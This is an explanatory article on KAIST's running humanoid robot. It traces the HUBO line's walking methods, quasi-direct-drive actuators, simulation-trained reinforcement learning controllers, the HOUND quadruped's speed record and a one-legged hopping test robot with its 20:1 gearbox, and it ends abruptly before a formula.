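# The KAIST humanoid that runs, jumps and kicks a soccer ball

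## What the robot is, and how humanoids walked before learned control

The KAIST humanoid is a two-legged robot that stands about 165 cm tall and weighs about 75 kg. Engineers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in Daejeon, South Korea, built it around motors and gearboxes they designed themselves. In March 2026 they released a video of the version called v0.7. Tech Edition's *South Korean humanoid robot showcases lifelike movement in new test video* describes the robot jogging, jumping, moonwalking and kicking a ball toward a goal. *Humanoid robot shows speed and real skill* (James-Rodil, 2026) also describes a sprint across a soccer field with a change of direction.

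A neural network trained in simulation controls the robot's running, jumping and kicking. KAIST's earlier humanoids walked by a different method and ran only slowly. The new robot differs from them in its gears as much as in its software.

### Joints, motors and gears

Engineers count a robot's degrees of freedom, one for each independent way a joint can move. A knee, like a door hinge, has one. An ankle has two, because the foot can tilt forward and back and from side to side. The hip adds three more, so a humanoid leg usually has six.

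Torque is turning force, equal to the push multiplied by its distance from the axis, which is why a long wrench loosens a nut that a short one won't. If a 75 kg robot balances on one bent leg with the knee 15 cm in front of its center of mass, the knee has to hold about 110 newton-meters, roughly the pull of an 11 kg weight at the end of a one-meter bar. When four-legged robots run, the vertical force from the ground can reach three times their body weight, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), a review that the head of the KAIST project co-wrote. At that load, the same knee would need about 330 newton-meters.

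Ordinary electric motors are bad at this because they spin fast but with little turning force, or torque. A gearbox between the motor and the joint trades speed for torque, as a low gear does for a cyclist on a hill. The motor, gearbox and drive electronics together are called an actuator. The gear ratio is the number of turns the motor makes for each turn of the joint. With a ratio of 100, ignoring friction, the joint has 100 times the motor's torque and a hundredth of its speed.

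A high gear ratio makes a joint hard to turn from the outside. The spinning part of the motor resists as if its weight were multiplied by the square of the gear ratio, which is 100 times at a ratio of 10 and 10,000 times at a ratio of 100. Friction in the gears adds to the resistance. Frey and colleagues describe the result as a joint that an outside force cannot turn, and whose torque the robot cannot control without extra sensors or mechanisms. Hae-Won Park, who leads the KAIST project, told Popular Science that hitting the linkage of such a joint with a hammer could shatter the gear teeth. A running robot's foot takes that kind of blow at every step, so the new robot uses quasi-direct drive, which combines a strong motor with a low gear ratio.

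### Why running is harder than walking

A walking robot always has at least one foot on the ground, so it can push against the ground at any moment to correct a lean. Running has a flight phase, with both feet in the air. *Chasing Stability* (2025), a paper on running with the Unitree G1 humanoid, models the gait as alternating between one-foot support and flight, with zero ground force during flight. Gravity is then the only force that matters, and the robot's center of mass follows the arc set at takeoff. Swinging an arm or a leg can turn the torso, but it can't change that arc or remove any spin the whole body had at takeoff.

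Small errors at takeoff therefore grow until the next foot lands. A robot that leaves the ground rising at half a meter per second stays in the air for about a tenth of a second. If it is also pitching forward at one radian per second, it lands tilted nearly six degrees further forward than at takeoff, and it has only a short stance to correct the tilt before the next takeoff.

The landing is also an impact. The foot stops almost at once, and the force on the leg rises faster than most control loops can react, so what happens depends largely on the mechanics of the joint. Jumping has the same difficulties over a longer period, and taking off is easier than controlling the flight and landing. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a jump into squat, takeoff, flight, landing and recovery to standing, and treats posture in the air and absorption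 of the landing as part of what makes a jump robust.

### How HUBO walked

KAIST's humanoids began with Jun-Ho Oh, a professor of mechanical engineering. Oh told Joanne Pransky in *The essential interview* (2017) that Japanese humanoids such as Honda's ASIMO made him curious in 2001 whether he could build something similar. He completed HUBO in 2004. The budget averaged about $500,000 a year over the six years that led to its successor, HUBO2, and the team had to use off-the-shelf motors and gears. *Mechanical Design of Humanoid Robot Platform KHR-3* (Ill-Woo Park, Kim and colleagues, 2005) gives HUBO's height as 125 cm and its weight as 55 kg, with 41 degrees of freedom.

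The year after HUBO's completion, Oh (2005), in *오감을 가진 로봇 꿈꾼다* ("Dreaming of a robot with five senses"), explained to Korean readers why two-legged walking is hard. In static walking, the center of mass always stays above the supporting feet. In dynamic walking, it moves outside that area, so the walker keeps falling onto the next foot. People walk dynamically, which is faster and takes less energy. Researchers in the 1970s thought this was nearly impossible for a machine, until the zero-moment point gave them a way to plan it. Waseda University in Japan was the first to succeed, in 1985.

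The zero-moment point is the spot on the ground at which the ground's push has no tendency to tip the robot over. While it lies inside the sole, the foot stays flat. When it reaches the edge, the foot begins to roll. For a robot whose center of mass stays at a constant height h, its position is

x_zmp = x_com − (h / g) · a

where x_com is the position of the center of mass, a is its horizontal acceleration and g is the acceleration of gravity. Oh tabulated the ratio h/g for robots of different sizes. For a center of mass at 0.8 m, about right for a robot of HUBO's size, it is 0.08, so every meter per second squared of acceleration shifts the point by 8 cm. If the sole reaches 10 cm behind the center of mass, a forward acceleration of about 1.2 meters per second squared uses all of it up. That is enough for careful steps and leaves little room for a sprint.

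KHR-2, HUBO's direct predecessor, used this method. An operator chose the step length, the step period and a few other settings. Software computed the whole walking pattern from them, converted it into joint angles and sent new target angles to the joints 100 times a second. *Experimental realization of dynamic walking of the biped humanoid robot KHR-2* describes a standard pattern, which the team designed after observing human walking, and corrections to it based on measurements of the zero-moment point and the body's tilt. The robot reached 1 km/h on a treadmill.

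Stiff, high-ratio gears suited this approach well. The joints moved to their planned positions with little disturbance from the load, and the impacts at 1 km/h were mild. But Oh noted that a muscle produces force while a geared motor produces speed, so a humanoid built from geared motors needs torque sensors in its joints, which complicate both planning and control.

This scheme fails for running because there is no ground force in flight, and so no zero-moment point to keep inside the sole. Cho (2009), in a KAIST doctoral thesis that Oh supervised, found a way around this. Cho first made a pattern in which the joint movements repeat from step to step. That alone does not make the motion of the whole body repeat, because nothing holds the robot in place while it is airborne. So he treated the robot as if it stood on points instead of flat feet, computed how its state at the start of one step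 determines its state at the start of the next, and searched for a state that leads back to itself. He used the result to alter the path of the ankles, and separately added a twist of the trunk to cancel the spin that the legs cause. All of this was done before the robot moved, and the robot still needed several balance controllers to stay up.

KAIST's older humanoids could run. *Online Balance Controllers for a Hopping and Running Humanoid Robot* (2011) reports a top speed of 3.24 km/h for HUBO2, slower than most people walk. The older robots, which used pre-computed patterns and bought-in gears, got no faster than this.

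The line's greatest success came in June 2015 at the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which did not reward running. DARPA, the US defense research agency, held the contest to encourage the development of robots that could help after disasters such as the Fukushima nuclear accident. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, turning a valve, drilling a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. KAIST (2015) reports that its 173 cm, 82 kg robot, DRC-HUBO+, finished all eight in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, six minutes ahead of the runner-up in a field of 24 teams, and won $2 million.

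DRC-HUBO+ had wheels on its knees. Oh told Pransky that he had watched most teams struggle with two-legged walking at the 2013 trials and concluded that algorithms that worked in demonstrations would not be reliable in practice. So the robot knelt and rolled over longer distances. He guessed that the winning robot would repeat its performance only 70% or 80% of the time, on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

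### Training a controller by trial and error

With reinforcement learning, engineers write a formula that scores behavior, and a training program searches for movements that score well, so nobody computes the steps in advance.

The search runs as a loop. At each tick, typically 50 to 200 times per simulated second, a neural network called the policy receives the angles and speeds of the joints, the tilt and rotation of the body, and a command such as "forward at two meters per second". Together these inputs are called the observation. The network outputs a target angle for every joint, called the action. A physics simulator computes how the robot's body moves over the next instant, and the scoring formula turns the outcome into a number, the reward. After many ticks, the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. The loop then repeats,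 though at first the simulated robot mostly falls over.

For example, Choe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Design of a 3-DOF Hopping Robot with an Optimized Gearbox*, rewarded a one-legged test robot for matching its commanded speed. This part of the reward is exp(−5e²), where e is the difference between commanded and actual speed in meters per second. A perfect match earns 1, an error of 0.2 earns 0.82, and an error of 0.5 earns 0.29. The total falls if the foot slips, the commands are jerky, the body leans or the torque is high. Other terms steer the rhythm of the hops and the height of the foot, so the designers still shape the gait through the reward, while training determines the details of the movement.

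The algorithm maximizes the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write this as the expected value of Σ γ^t · R_t, where R_t is the reward at tick t and γ is a number just below 1. At γ = 0.99 and 50 ticks a second, a reward one second away counts for 60% of its value, and one five seconds away for 8%. Because future rewards count, training can produce a crouch before a jump, even though the crouch earns no reward at the time.

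All this takes far more practice than a real robot could survive. Park's team runs about 400 simulated copies of the robot at once, each under different conditions, and trains one network on all of them. Popular Science reports that this fits a year of practice into about four hours. Running 400 copies for four hours gives only 1,600 hours of practice, and a year has 8,760, so if these figures are right, each copy must also run five or six times faster than a physical robot would. Park said half a day of training is enough to get a robot walking. Four hundred copies is a modest number, since current simulators can run thousands on graphics chips.

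The policy does not drive the motors directly. A faster, simpler controller in each actuator compares the target angle with the actual one and computes a torque, much as a spring and a damper would:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

With a stiffness of 200 newton-meters per radian, a knee that is 0.1 radian short of its target gets a torque of 20 newton-meters. The joint doesn't have to reach the target, so a policy can control force by setting a target well beyond the reachable angle to make the spring push harder. KHR-2's joints also received target angles, 100 times a second. The command is still a target angle, but the source of the targets has changed, and so has how readily the joint gives way when contact with the ground pushes it off target.

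The main weakness of training in simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulation and hardware that makes a policy fail on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two things that people often confuse: how much the simulated world differs from the real one, and how much worse a given policy performs when it moves from one to the other. The first can never be zero, because real links bend, gears have play, and contact between a foot and the ground is much more complex than in any fast simulator. Simulators also rarely model the battery, whose voltage sags under load and lowers the torque a motor can reach just when the robot is working hardest. A policy can also come to depend on flaws in the simulator, and so perform very well there using methods that don't work on the real robot.

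The simulator doesn't have to be perfect, however, if the policy can tolerate how it differs from the real robot. A common method is to vary friction, masses and other properties at random during training, so that the real robot resembles one more variation. Frey and colleagues note a drawback, which is that the policy becomes an average solution that isn't tailored to any particular robot. The other approach is to reduce the difference between the simulator and the robot. Most simulators represent gear friction poorly, and joints with high gear ratios have a lot of it. A low ratio makes the real leg behave more like the simulated one, so the choice that protects the gears from impacts also helps the training carry over to the real robot.

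### Hae-Won Park and the Hubo Lab

Hae-Won Park has directed the Humanoid Robot Research Center, better known as the Hubo Lab, since February 2020. His doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, finished in 2012, dealt with controlling a two-legged walker on rough terrain. He then spent three years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Sangbae Kim, working on the MIT Cheetah, an electric four-legged robot that gallops and jumps over obstacles. After a post at the University of Illinois, he came to KAIST in 2019. There he considered hydraulics as well as electric motors, and in 2021 he and Oh published a design for a compact hydraulic power unit for two-legged robots.

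Park also leads the Dynamic Robot Control and Design Laboratory, which Tech Edition names as the lab behind v0.7. When KAIST announced the robot's legs in September 2025, it credited both Park's team and the Hubo Lab, and Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Independently Develops Lower Body Platform for Next-Generation Humanoid Robots* named the doctoral student JongHun Choe as first author of the research. The team had designed and made its own motors, gearboxes and motor drivers, which Oh had needed to buy. Jemin Hwangbo's group at KAIST is responsible for the arms and Kim's group at MIT for the hands, while other KAIST groups work on navigation and on handling objects by sight.

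Park's group still works on four-legged robots too. In July 2026 KAIST announced that his team had developed a single controller that lets a four-legged robot switch between walking, running and jumping as the terrain requires.

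## Motors and training limits worked out on a four-legged robot, 2019 to 2023

Quasi-direct drive for legged robots came from MIT, where Hae-Won Park had worked on the Cheetah. After Park moved to KAIST in 2019, his laboratory built HOUND, a 45 kg four-legged robot, with its own version of the drive. The team also used HOUND to work out how to include a real motor's limits in simulated training. It later used both the motors and the training method for the humanoid.

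### A wide motor and a small gearbox

A designer who cuts the gear ratio from 100 to 10 needs a motor with ten times the torque. MIT's *Optimal Actuator Design* explains how to get it by widening the motor. The motor's coils push on magnets mounted on the rotor, the spinning part. If the magnets sit twice as far from the axis, there is room for twice as many and each push has twice the leverage, so the torque quadruples while the mass only doubles. The Cheetah's designers chose the widest motor that would fit in the shoulder, and then needed only one set of gears, with a ratio of 5.8.

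The leg still needed some gearing. In *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, Wensing, Wang and colleagues calculated that a motor strong enough to drive the leg directly would have been 76 cm across and 5 mm thick.

"Proprioceptive" in their title refers to sensing the body from the inside. Because there is so little gearing between the motor and the foot, the motor's current is a fair guide to the force at the foot, and the robot needs no force sensor there. The method is fast but not very precise. When the team commanded a Cheetah leg to push with 100 newtons, the force at the foot rose in about 3.4 milliseconds, but during free bounding the vertical force was off by 14% to 23% on average.

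For running, changing a leg's force quickly matters more than controlling it precisely. When the Cheetah bounds at 6 m/s, each foot is on the ground for about 60 milliseconds. *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots* (Katz, 2018), a thesis from the same MIT laboratory, compares the alternatives. One is to put a spring between a high-ratio gearbox and the joint. The spring protects the gears from impacts, but the motor has to wind it up before the force changes. In a simple leg model by Wensing and colleagues, a spring like those in StarlETH, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, cuts the rate at which the leg can vary its force from about 80 cycles a second to 13.5. One cycle then takes 74 milliseconds, longer than the Cheetah's foot stays on the ground. Hydraulic cylinders withstand impacts well, but Katz notes that they waste energy in the moving fluid and the valves.

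Quasi-direct drive adds weight and heat. In the Cheetah's shoulder module, which drives the hip and the knee, the motors make up 2.00 kg of the 3.65 kg total and the gears 0.42 kg. A motor's torque rises roughly in proportion to its current, but the heat in its coils rises with the square of the current. The knee motor that KAIST built in 2025 draws 50 amperes to produce the joint's peak torque of 320 newton-meters, according to Choe and colleagues. With half the gear ratio, it would need about 100 amperes and give off four times the heat. Even standing on bent knees heats the motors, because they have to produce torque even when nothing moves.

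A running robot can tolerate this because it needs high torque only for a fraction of each step, and the motor coils take time to heat up. Wensing and colleagues note that a robot carrying loads at walking pace might do better with a higher gear ratio.

### How heavy a motor feels at the joint

The motor's resistance at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio because the ratio acts twice. The rotor turns N times as fast as the joint, where N is the gear ratio, so it needs N times the acceleration. The gearbox then multiplies the torque required by N once more on its way to the joint. The rotor therefore feels as if its inertia, its resistance to being spun up, were

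inertia at the joint = N² × rotor inertia

The rotor of KAIST's 2025 knee motor has an inertia of 0.000922 kg m². With the gear ratio of 20 that the team chose, the rotor's effective inertia at the knee is 20² × 0.000922, or about 0.37 kg m². With a ratio of 200, it would be 200² × 0.000922, or about 37 kg m².

That robot's calf is 41 cm long and weighs 3.89 kg, and its foot weighs 0.96 kg. If the calf were a uniform rod with the foot at its end, their combined inertia around the knee would be about 0.38 kg m². So at 20:1 the motor adds about as much inertia as the lower leg it moves, and at 200:1 it would add about a hundred times as much. The joint would also turn at only 1 radian per second instead of 10, which is far too slow for running.

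This comparison is somewhat unfair to high gear ratios, because engineers would pair a 200:1 gearbox with a smaller motor. The table below applies the formula to real joints, using Wensing and colleagues' figures for the MIT Cheetah and for HUBO Plus, one of KAIST's older humanoids, and KAIST's specifications for HOUND.

| Joint | Rotor inertia (kg m²) | Gear ratio | Inertia at the joint (kg m²) |
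|---|---|---|---|
| HUBO Plus | 0.0000033 | 160 | 0.085 |
| MIT Cheetah | 0.00030 | 5.8 | 0.010 |
| HOUND, hip | 0.00088 | 4 | 0.014 |
| HOUND, knee | 0.00088 | 7.9 | 0.056 |
| KAIST test robot of 2025, knee | 0.00092 | 20 | 0.37 |

HUBO Plus has 28 times the Cheetah's gear ratio but only about eight times the inertia at the joint, because its rotor is small. The new knee has over four times the inertia of HUBO Plus's joints. It has to drive a much larger robot, and Choe and colleagues explain that a motor that fits in a humanoid's joint can't supply enough torque without a higher gear ratio than four-legged robots use.

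Wensing and colleagues show that a low gear ratio helps because it needs fewer gears, which have mass, inertia and friction of their own. With perfect gears, a low ratio would have no advantage. Making a motor twice as wide and half as long keeps its mass the same and doubles its torque, so a joint that needs a fixed torque can use half the gear ratio. But the rotor's inertia quadruples, which cancels the gain from halving the ratio, and the motor adds as much inertia to the joint as before.

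To compare whole legs, Wensing and colleagues scored how well each robot softens the impact of a landing. The score is 0 if the leg behaves as though its joints were locked and 1 if the joints give way so freely that the impact vanishes. They also scored an imaginary version of each robot with springs in its joints, which keep the motor's inertia from reaching the foot. The real Cheetah scored 90% as high as its sprung version, and HUBO only 52%. HUBO's deficit comes partly from heavy motors low in its legs, not just from its gearing.

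Katz worked out what the impact does to the gear teeth. If a moving leg stops dead, the gears have to stop the rotor as well, and the peak torque on the gear next to the motor is

peak gear torque = joint speed × N × rotor inertia × ω

where ω, in radians per second, is the natural frequency at which the motor and leg vibrate against the ground. It also limits how quickly the leg can vary its force. If ω stays the same, ten times the gear ratio means ten times the load on the teeth. In a leg of fixed stiffness the load grows by less than that, because the motor feels heavier at the higher ratio and ω falls, but then the leg also responds more slowly. Katz's own small actuator, with a ratio of 6, could survive a collision at its top speed of 40 radians per second as long as the leg vibrated at no more than 101 cycles a second. Its gears could take about four times the torque that the motor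 could produce. The motor therefore has little power to soften a hard landing by moving out of the way, and the mechanics have to absorb the blow.

### What gears do to the sim-to-real gap

Park told Popular Science that joint friction is a big reason trained policies fail on real robots, and that his team cut the gear ratio to about a tenth of the conventional level.

A gearbox with a ratio of N multiplies the motor's friction by N at the joint. Suppose the motor and first gear resist turning with 0.05 newton-meters. At the joint, that becomes 1 newton-meter with a ratio of 20 and 10 with a ratio of 200. HOUND's joint controllers produce 50 newton-meters per radian of error, so a correction of 0.1 radian produces 5 newton-meters, which is enough to move the leg at 20:1 but not at 200:1. In a frictionless simulator the leg moves anyway, so a policy trained there learns to rely on small corrections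 that do nothing on a real robot with 200:1 gearing.

Adding friction to the simulator helps only if engineers know how much to add. Gear friction varies with load and with whether the motor is driving the leg or the leg is driving the motor. MIT's page lists this directional loss among the effects that had no adequate model. By contrast, Katz reports that friction and other effects caused torque errors of about 10% in the low-ratio joints of the Cheetah 3, and that the controllers did not need to correct for them.

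Inertia is easier to simulate, since a single number per joint describes the rotor. But the same percentage error matters more when that number is large. At a 20:1 gear ratio, accelerating the 2025 knee at 100 radians per second squared takes 37 newton-meters for the rotor alone, so a 5% error in the rotor's inertia changes the torque by less than 2 newton-meters. With the same rotor at 200:1, a 5% error would be more than 180 newton-meters, over half of the real knee's peak torque.

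Park says the training carried over to the real robot after the change of gears. The Popular Science interview includes no supporting measurements, such as a comparison of the same policy on joints with high and low gear ratios. The physics is sound, but the size of the benefit is unknown. KAIST did publish an experiment on the other half of Park's approach, making the simulator match the motor.

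### The torque a motor can deliver at speed

An electric motor that spins is also a generator. It produces a voltage that opposes the battery's and grows with speed, and only the voltage left over can drive current through the coils. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, write the balance as

V = (R / K_t) · τ + ω / K_v

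where V is the voltage applied, R the resistance of the coils, τ the torque and ω now the speed of the motor. K_t is the torque per ampere, and K_v is the speed at which the motor generates one volt. The first term is the voltage that the torque requires and the second is the counter-voltage. Their sum has to stay between plus and minus the battery voltage, so the faster the motor turns, the less torque it can produce.

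The second limit arises at high currents, where the iron in the motor saturates and extra current adds less and less torque. Shin and colleagues define the peak as the torque at which the motor falls 20% short of a straight-line relation between current and torque. This is a recommended limit, since a motor can exceed it briefly at the risk of burning out its coils.

An imaginary motor reaches 100 radians per second with no load. Its battery could drive it to 100 newton-meters at standstill, but its iron saturates at 50. The motor can deliver the full 50 newton-meters at speeds up to 50 radians per second, 25 at 75 radians per second, and none at 100. On a graph of torque against speed, these limits form a flat top followed by a slope, and the roughly trapezoidal shape is called the motor operating region.

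Many simulators use a simpler shape, a rectangle set by one torque limit and one speed limit per joint. These are the limits stored in URDF, the standard file format for describing robots. The rectangle lets the imaginary motor produce 50 newton-meters at 100 radians per second, which is 5 kilowatts, while the real motor never exceeds 2.5 kilowatts. A policy trained with the rectangle can therefore learn to run using more power than the real motor can supply.

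The region is larger when the motor brakes, because the counter-voltage then adds to the battery's voltage instead of opposing it. At 75 radians per second, the imaginary motor can speed a joint up with only 25 newton-meters but slow it down with the full 50. This matters for running because legs brake at every landing. Shin and colleagues point out that earlier work at MIT on a humanoid's acrobatics used measured motor limits but left out the braking side. Braking also sends current back to the battery, so the KAIST team charged HOUND's battery to 81 volts instead of the full 84 to leave room for it.

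### Cutting torque during training

HOUND's policy outputs target joint angles 100 times a second, and a spring-and-damper formula converts them into torques. The KAIST team added a step to the simulation that converts each joint's torque and speed into those of the motor driving it and checks whether they fall within the motor's operating region. If they don't, the simulation reduces the torque to the most the motor could deliver at that speed, converts the result back to a joint torque, and applies it to the simulated leg.

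The conversion has to account for both joints, because HOUND's hip and knee motors share one housing. When the hip turns, it also turns part of the knee's gearbox, so the knee motor's speed depends on both joints. As the iron in a motor saturates, torque stops rising in proportion to current. The team measured this shortfall and raised the current on the real robot to compensate.

Cutting the torque keeps the simulated robot from making movements that the real one can't. It also changed what the policy learned to output. The reward includes a penalty for abrupt changes in the target angles, and a policy usually needs an abrupt change to produce an excessive torque. The benefit of the extra torque may outweigh the penalty when there is no limit, but the limit removes that benefit and leaves the penalty. Shin and colleagues counted the torque commands that fell outside the region in each round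 of training. The share of these impossible commands rose with the commanded speeds, but it settled at a much lower level in the training runs with the limit.

The limits come from a motor's specification sheet, so a laboratory that buys its motors could use the same method. Popular Science describes the torque data as an advantage of designing motors in-house, but that advantage probably applies more to the measured correction for saturation than to the operating region.

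Other groups have used different methods to make simulated motors behave more like real ones. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. In one, Jemin Hwangbo, whose group now builds the KAIST humanoid's arms, worked with colleagues to train a neural network to imitate the motors of the robot ANYmal, and they beat its previous top speed by 25%. In the other, a team adjusted the simulation of Boston Dynamics' Spot to fit measurements of the real robot, which raised its speed from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. One equation and a peak torque were enough for HOUND because its joints lack the springs that make ANYmal's joints hard to describe with a formula.

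### HOUND and its training

HOUND's body is 70 cm long and 20 cm wide, and its thighs and calves measure 33 and 35 cm. The team chose the gear ratios with an optimization program that accounted for gear geometry and motor heating. For the running tests, they replaced the feet. A round foot makes ground contact easy to predict, but at high speed a robot uses only a small part of the curve. Shin and colleagues kept that part and cut away the rest, which left the calf with 38% of its original mass.

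Training began with speed commands of up to 1.5 m/s, and the team gradually raised the limit to 7 m/s. The penalties for torque and joint speed grow as the robot runs faster, and eventually ignoring the command scored better than following it. The team therefore increased the reward for matching the commanded speed during training. They also rewarded a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs touch the ground together. Without this reward, the load had shifted to one side of the robot, and a single overloaded motor limited all the others.

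Park's figures of about 400 simulated copies and a year of practice in roughly four hours imply that each copy runs some 5.5 times faster than real time. The training described in the HOUND paper also used 400 copies. Each ran for 4 simulated seconds per round and made a decision every hundredth of a second, so a round produced 160,000 decisions and nearly 27 minutes of practice. At Park's pace, the computer would have to finish such a round in 0.73 seconds, including the time to update the network.

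That is plausible. Shin and colleagues needed about six hours on a workstation with one consumer graphics card, and at that pace a year of practice would require only 3.7 times real time. Park didn't say which robot his figures describe, but they fit the HOUND setup well.

### On the treadmill and the track

To test the effect of the motor limit, the team trained one controller with the full method and three others that each lacked one element. They ran HOUND on a treadmill with each controller, raising the speed in steps of 0.5 m/s and counting a speed if the robot held it for 10 seconds. HOUND reached 6.5 m/s with the full method, 6.0 m/s without the reward for trotting, and 5.5 m/s with the old feet. Without the motor limit, it reached only 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s.

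Tao and colleagues credit the motor model with a 44% gain in speed, from 4.5 to 6.5. The speed steps were coarse, though, and the true limits could lie anywhere up to the next step, so the gain could be anywhere from 30% to 56%. Shin and colleagues also give just one best speed for each version, and training the same version again might produce a somewhat different controller. But removing the motor limit reduced speed more than either of the other changes did.

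Both controllers, with and without the limit, had reached 6.5 m/s in simulation. Running that fast was therefore possible within the motors' abilities, but only the controller trained with the limit could do it on the real robot. Up to about 3.5 m/s, the two controllers earned less reward on the robot than in simulation by similar amounts. Above that speed, where running starts to demand torques outside the motors' limits, the loss stopped growing for the controller trained with the limit and kept growing for the other one until it fell. The difference appears at the speed where the theory predicts it, which is good evidence that the motor limit was the cause. One weakness is that the comparison used speeds that a neural network estimated from the robot's own sensors, because a motion-capture system couldn't easily measure the robot's speed on a treadmill.

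In the longest test at top speed, HOUND accelerated to 6.5 m/s in 8 seconds and stayed on the treadmill for 35 seconds. At 7 m/s it drifted backward until its feet left the belt. Its motors drew about 830 watts at top speed, calculated from the energy use that Shin and colleagues report. The previous record for an electric legged robot was 6.4 m/s, set by the MIT Cheetah 2, which Park had helped build. WildCat, a larger robot without electric drive, had been faster than either.

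On an athletics track, the team had HOUND accelerate to 5.9 m/s over 6.7 seconds and hold that speed. They suspect the soft surface kept it below its treadmill speed. It ran the 100 meters in 19.87 seconds, an average of 5.0 m/s, and completed all nine attempts without a fall. Guinness World Records dates the record, *Fastest 100 m by a quadrupedal robot*, to 26 October 2023 and announced it on 12 December. HOUND used a single controller for the whole run, including the standing start and the stop after the finish line that the rules required.

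The record lasted less than two years. In August 2025, Zhejiang University announced a time of 16.33 seconds for its White Rhino robot (*ZJU’s “White Rhino” smashes Guinness World Record for fastest quadrupedal robot*, 2025). In 2026, Tao and colleagues at the same university reported 12.2 seconds for their 36 kg robot BP2, with a top speed of 10.74 m/s outdoors and 13.2 m/s on a treadmill. KAIST has continued to use HOUND for other work, including the 2026 controller that switches between gaits on rough ground.

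The Zhejiang robots also give reason to doubt part of the reasoning behind HOUND, that legs should be as light as possible. Designers have followed this rule since the MIT Cheetah. Tao and colleagues calculate that reversing the swing of a thigh at 10 m/s takes about 250 newton-meters, 2.5 times what their motor can produce. In their model, the robot's other moving parts supply much of the difference by pushing on the thigh through the body, and heavier legs strengthen the effect. They studied only four-legged running, so it isn't clear how much this would help a two-legged robot. KAIST kept the swinging parts of the legs light in its next machine by placing the actuators near the top of each leg segment.

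## The one-legged test robot of 2025

After HOUND, Park's team built a one-legged hopping robot before moving to two legs. According to Popular Science, Park reasoned that a robot with no second foot to catch itself is the hardest case, and that if the training method could handle it, two legs would not be a problem. Choe and colleagues give a more practical reason. A hopper needs only a few motors, but it takes off, flies and lands at every step, so it can test actuators meant for a full pair of legs. The two-legged design would have 13 degrees of freedom, with six in each leg and one at the waist.

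The laboratory already had some experience with balancing on two legs. In *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, Kim, Lee and Park (2024) trained HOUND to stand up and run on its hind legs, reaching 3.6 m/s on a treadmill. But HOUND has point feet, and its gear ratios are too low for a human-sized leg. The hopper let the team try a flat foot, a powered ankle and a new gearbox on a machine that weighs only 12.45 kg.

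Park's argument is better for balance than for strength. With its knee 15 cm in front of its center of mass, the hopper needs about 18 newton-meters of torque to hold itself up, a sixth of what a 75 kg humanoid needs in the same pose. Ordinary hopping is therefore a weak test of whether the knee is strong enough, though a front flip did push the knee to its limits. The hopper also has no hip joint, so it can't test how a runner places one foot after the other to stay upright.

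The paper on the hopper seems to be the one KAIST promised for its two-legged robot. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that the team would share its results on the two-legged version at the Humanoids 2025 conference, but the only paper from that conference on KAIST's list of the laboratory's publications describes the hopper. That paper won the award for best oral paper.

### A leg with human proportions

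The team modeled the leg on a man 165 cm tall who weighs 75 kg, the size of the planned humanoid. The hopper's calf is 41 cm long and weighs 3.89 kg, compared with 40.8 cm and 3.56 kg for the man. Its foot is slightly lighter than the man's. The thigh is 35 cm long, about 3 cm too short, because the hip structure is missing. A dummy mass replaces that structure and brings the thigh to 7.60 kg, close to the man's 7.86 kg. The three segments add up to 84 cm, although Choe and colleagues also give the extended length as 89 cm.

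The hopper has three degrees of freedom, one in the knee and two in the ankle. The knee bends up to 130 degrees. It can also straighten completely, because the team wanted the humanoid to be able to walk with straight knees, as people do. The ankle's two motors sit next to each other above the joint, and linkages with ball joints connect them to the foot. The foot tilts sideways when the motors push in opposite directions and forward or back when they push in the same direction, so both motors can contribute when the foot pushes off.

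Most earlier hopping robots touched the ground at a single point, which makes the contact simpler to model but leaves the robot unable to stand still. The KAIST hopper has a flat foot about 20 cm long and 10 cm wide. It can stand on its one leg, but it has to handle landings on the heel, toe or an edge of the foot.

The computer and battery didn't fit near the hip, so both stay off the robot and connect to it through a cable. The computer exchanges data with the motor drivers 2,000 times a second. Keeping these parts off the robot makes it lighter, but the cable doesn't hold it up. The three actuators alone weigh 4.47 kg, more than a third of the robot's total weight.

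### How five gears make 20:1

The knee gearbox had to meet three conflicting demands. It needed a 20:1 ratio to produce enough torque, it had to be compact, and it needed a hole through the middle for the wiring.

Quasi-direct drive actuators usually use a planetary gearbox. It has a sun gear in the middle, several planet gears around it, and an outer ring gear with inward-facing teeth. The motor turns the sun gear while the ring stays still, so the planets roll around the sun and turn a frame called the carrier, which drives the joint. The gear ratio is the number of ring teeth divided by the number of sun teeth, plus 1. The hopper's ankle actuators use a single-stage planetary gearbox with a ratio of 8:1.

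At a ratio of 20:1, the ring would need 19 times as many teeth as the sun. The ring in the knee has 132 teeth, so the sun would have only about seven and would be 4 mm across, far too small for a hole that wires could run through.

The team instead chose a 3K gearbox, also called a Wolfrom gearbox. *COMPAct* (2025), a paper on automated actuator design, describes the layout. Each planet has two gears of different sizes, joined rigidly on one axis. One meshes with the sun and a fixed ring, and the other with a second ring, which drives the joint.

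| Gear in the knee | Teeth | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 44 | The motor turns it |
| Larger planet gear | 44 | Meshes with the sun and the fixed ring |
| Smaller planet gear | 32 | Meshes with the output ring |
| Fixed ring | 132 | Stays still |
| Output ring | 120 | Drives the knee through a linkage |

In one trip around the sun, the larger planet gear rolls along all 132 teeth of the fixed ring. It has 44 teeth, so it turns three times backward relative to the carrier. The smaller gear turns with it and pushes 3 × 32 = 96 teeth of the output ring backward. Meanwhile the carrier moves forward a full turn, or 120 teeth of the output ring. The output ring advances by the difference, 24 teeth, or a fifth of a turn. The sun turns 1 + 132/44 = 4 times for each trip, so the motor makes 20 turns for each turn of the output.

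Choe and colleagues put this into one formula:

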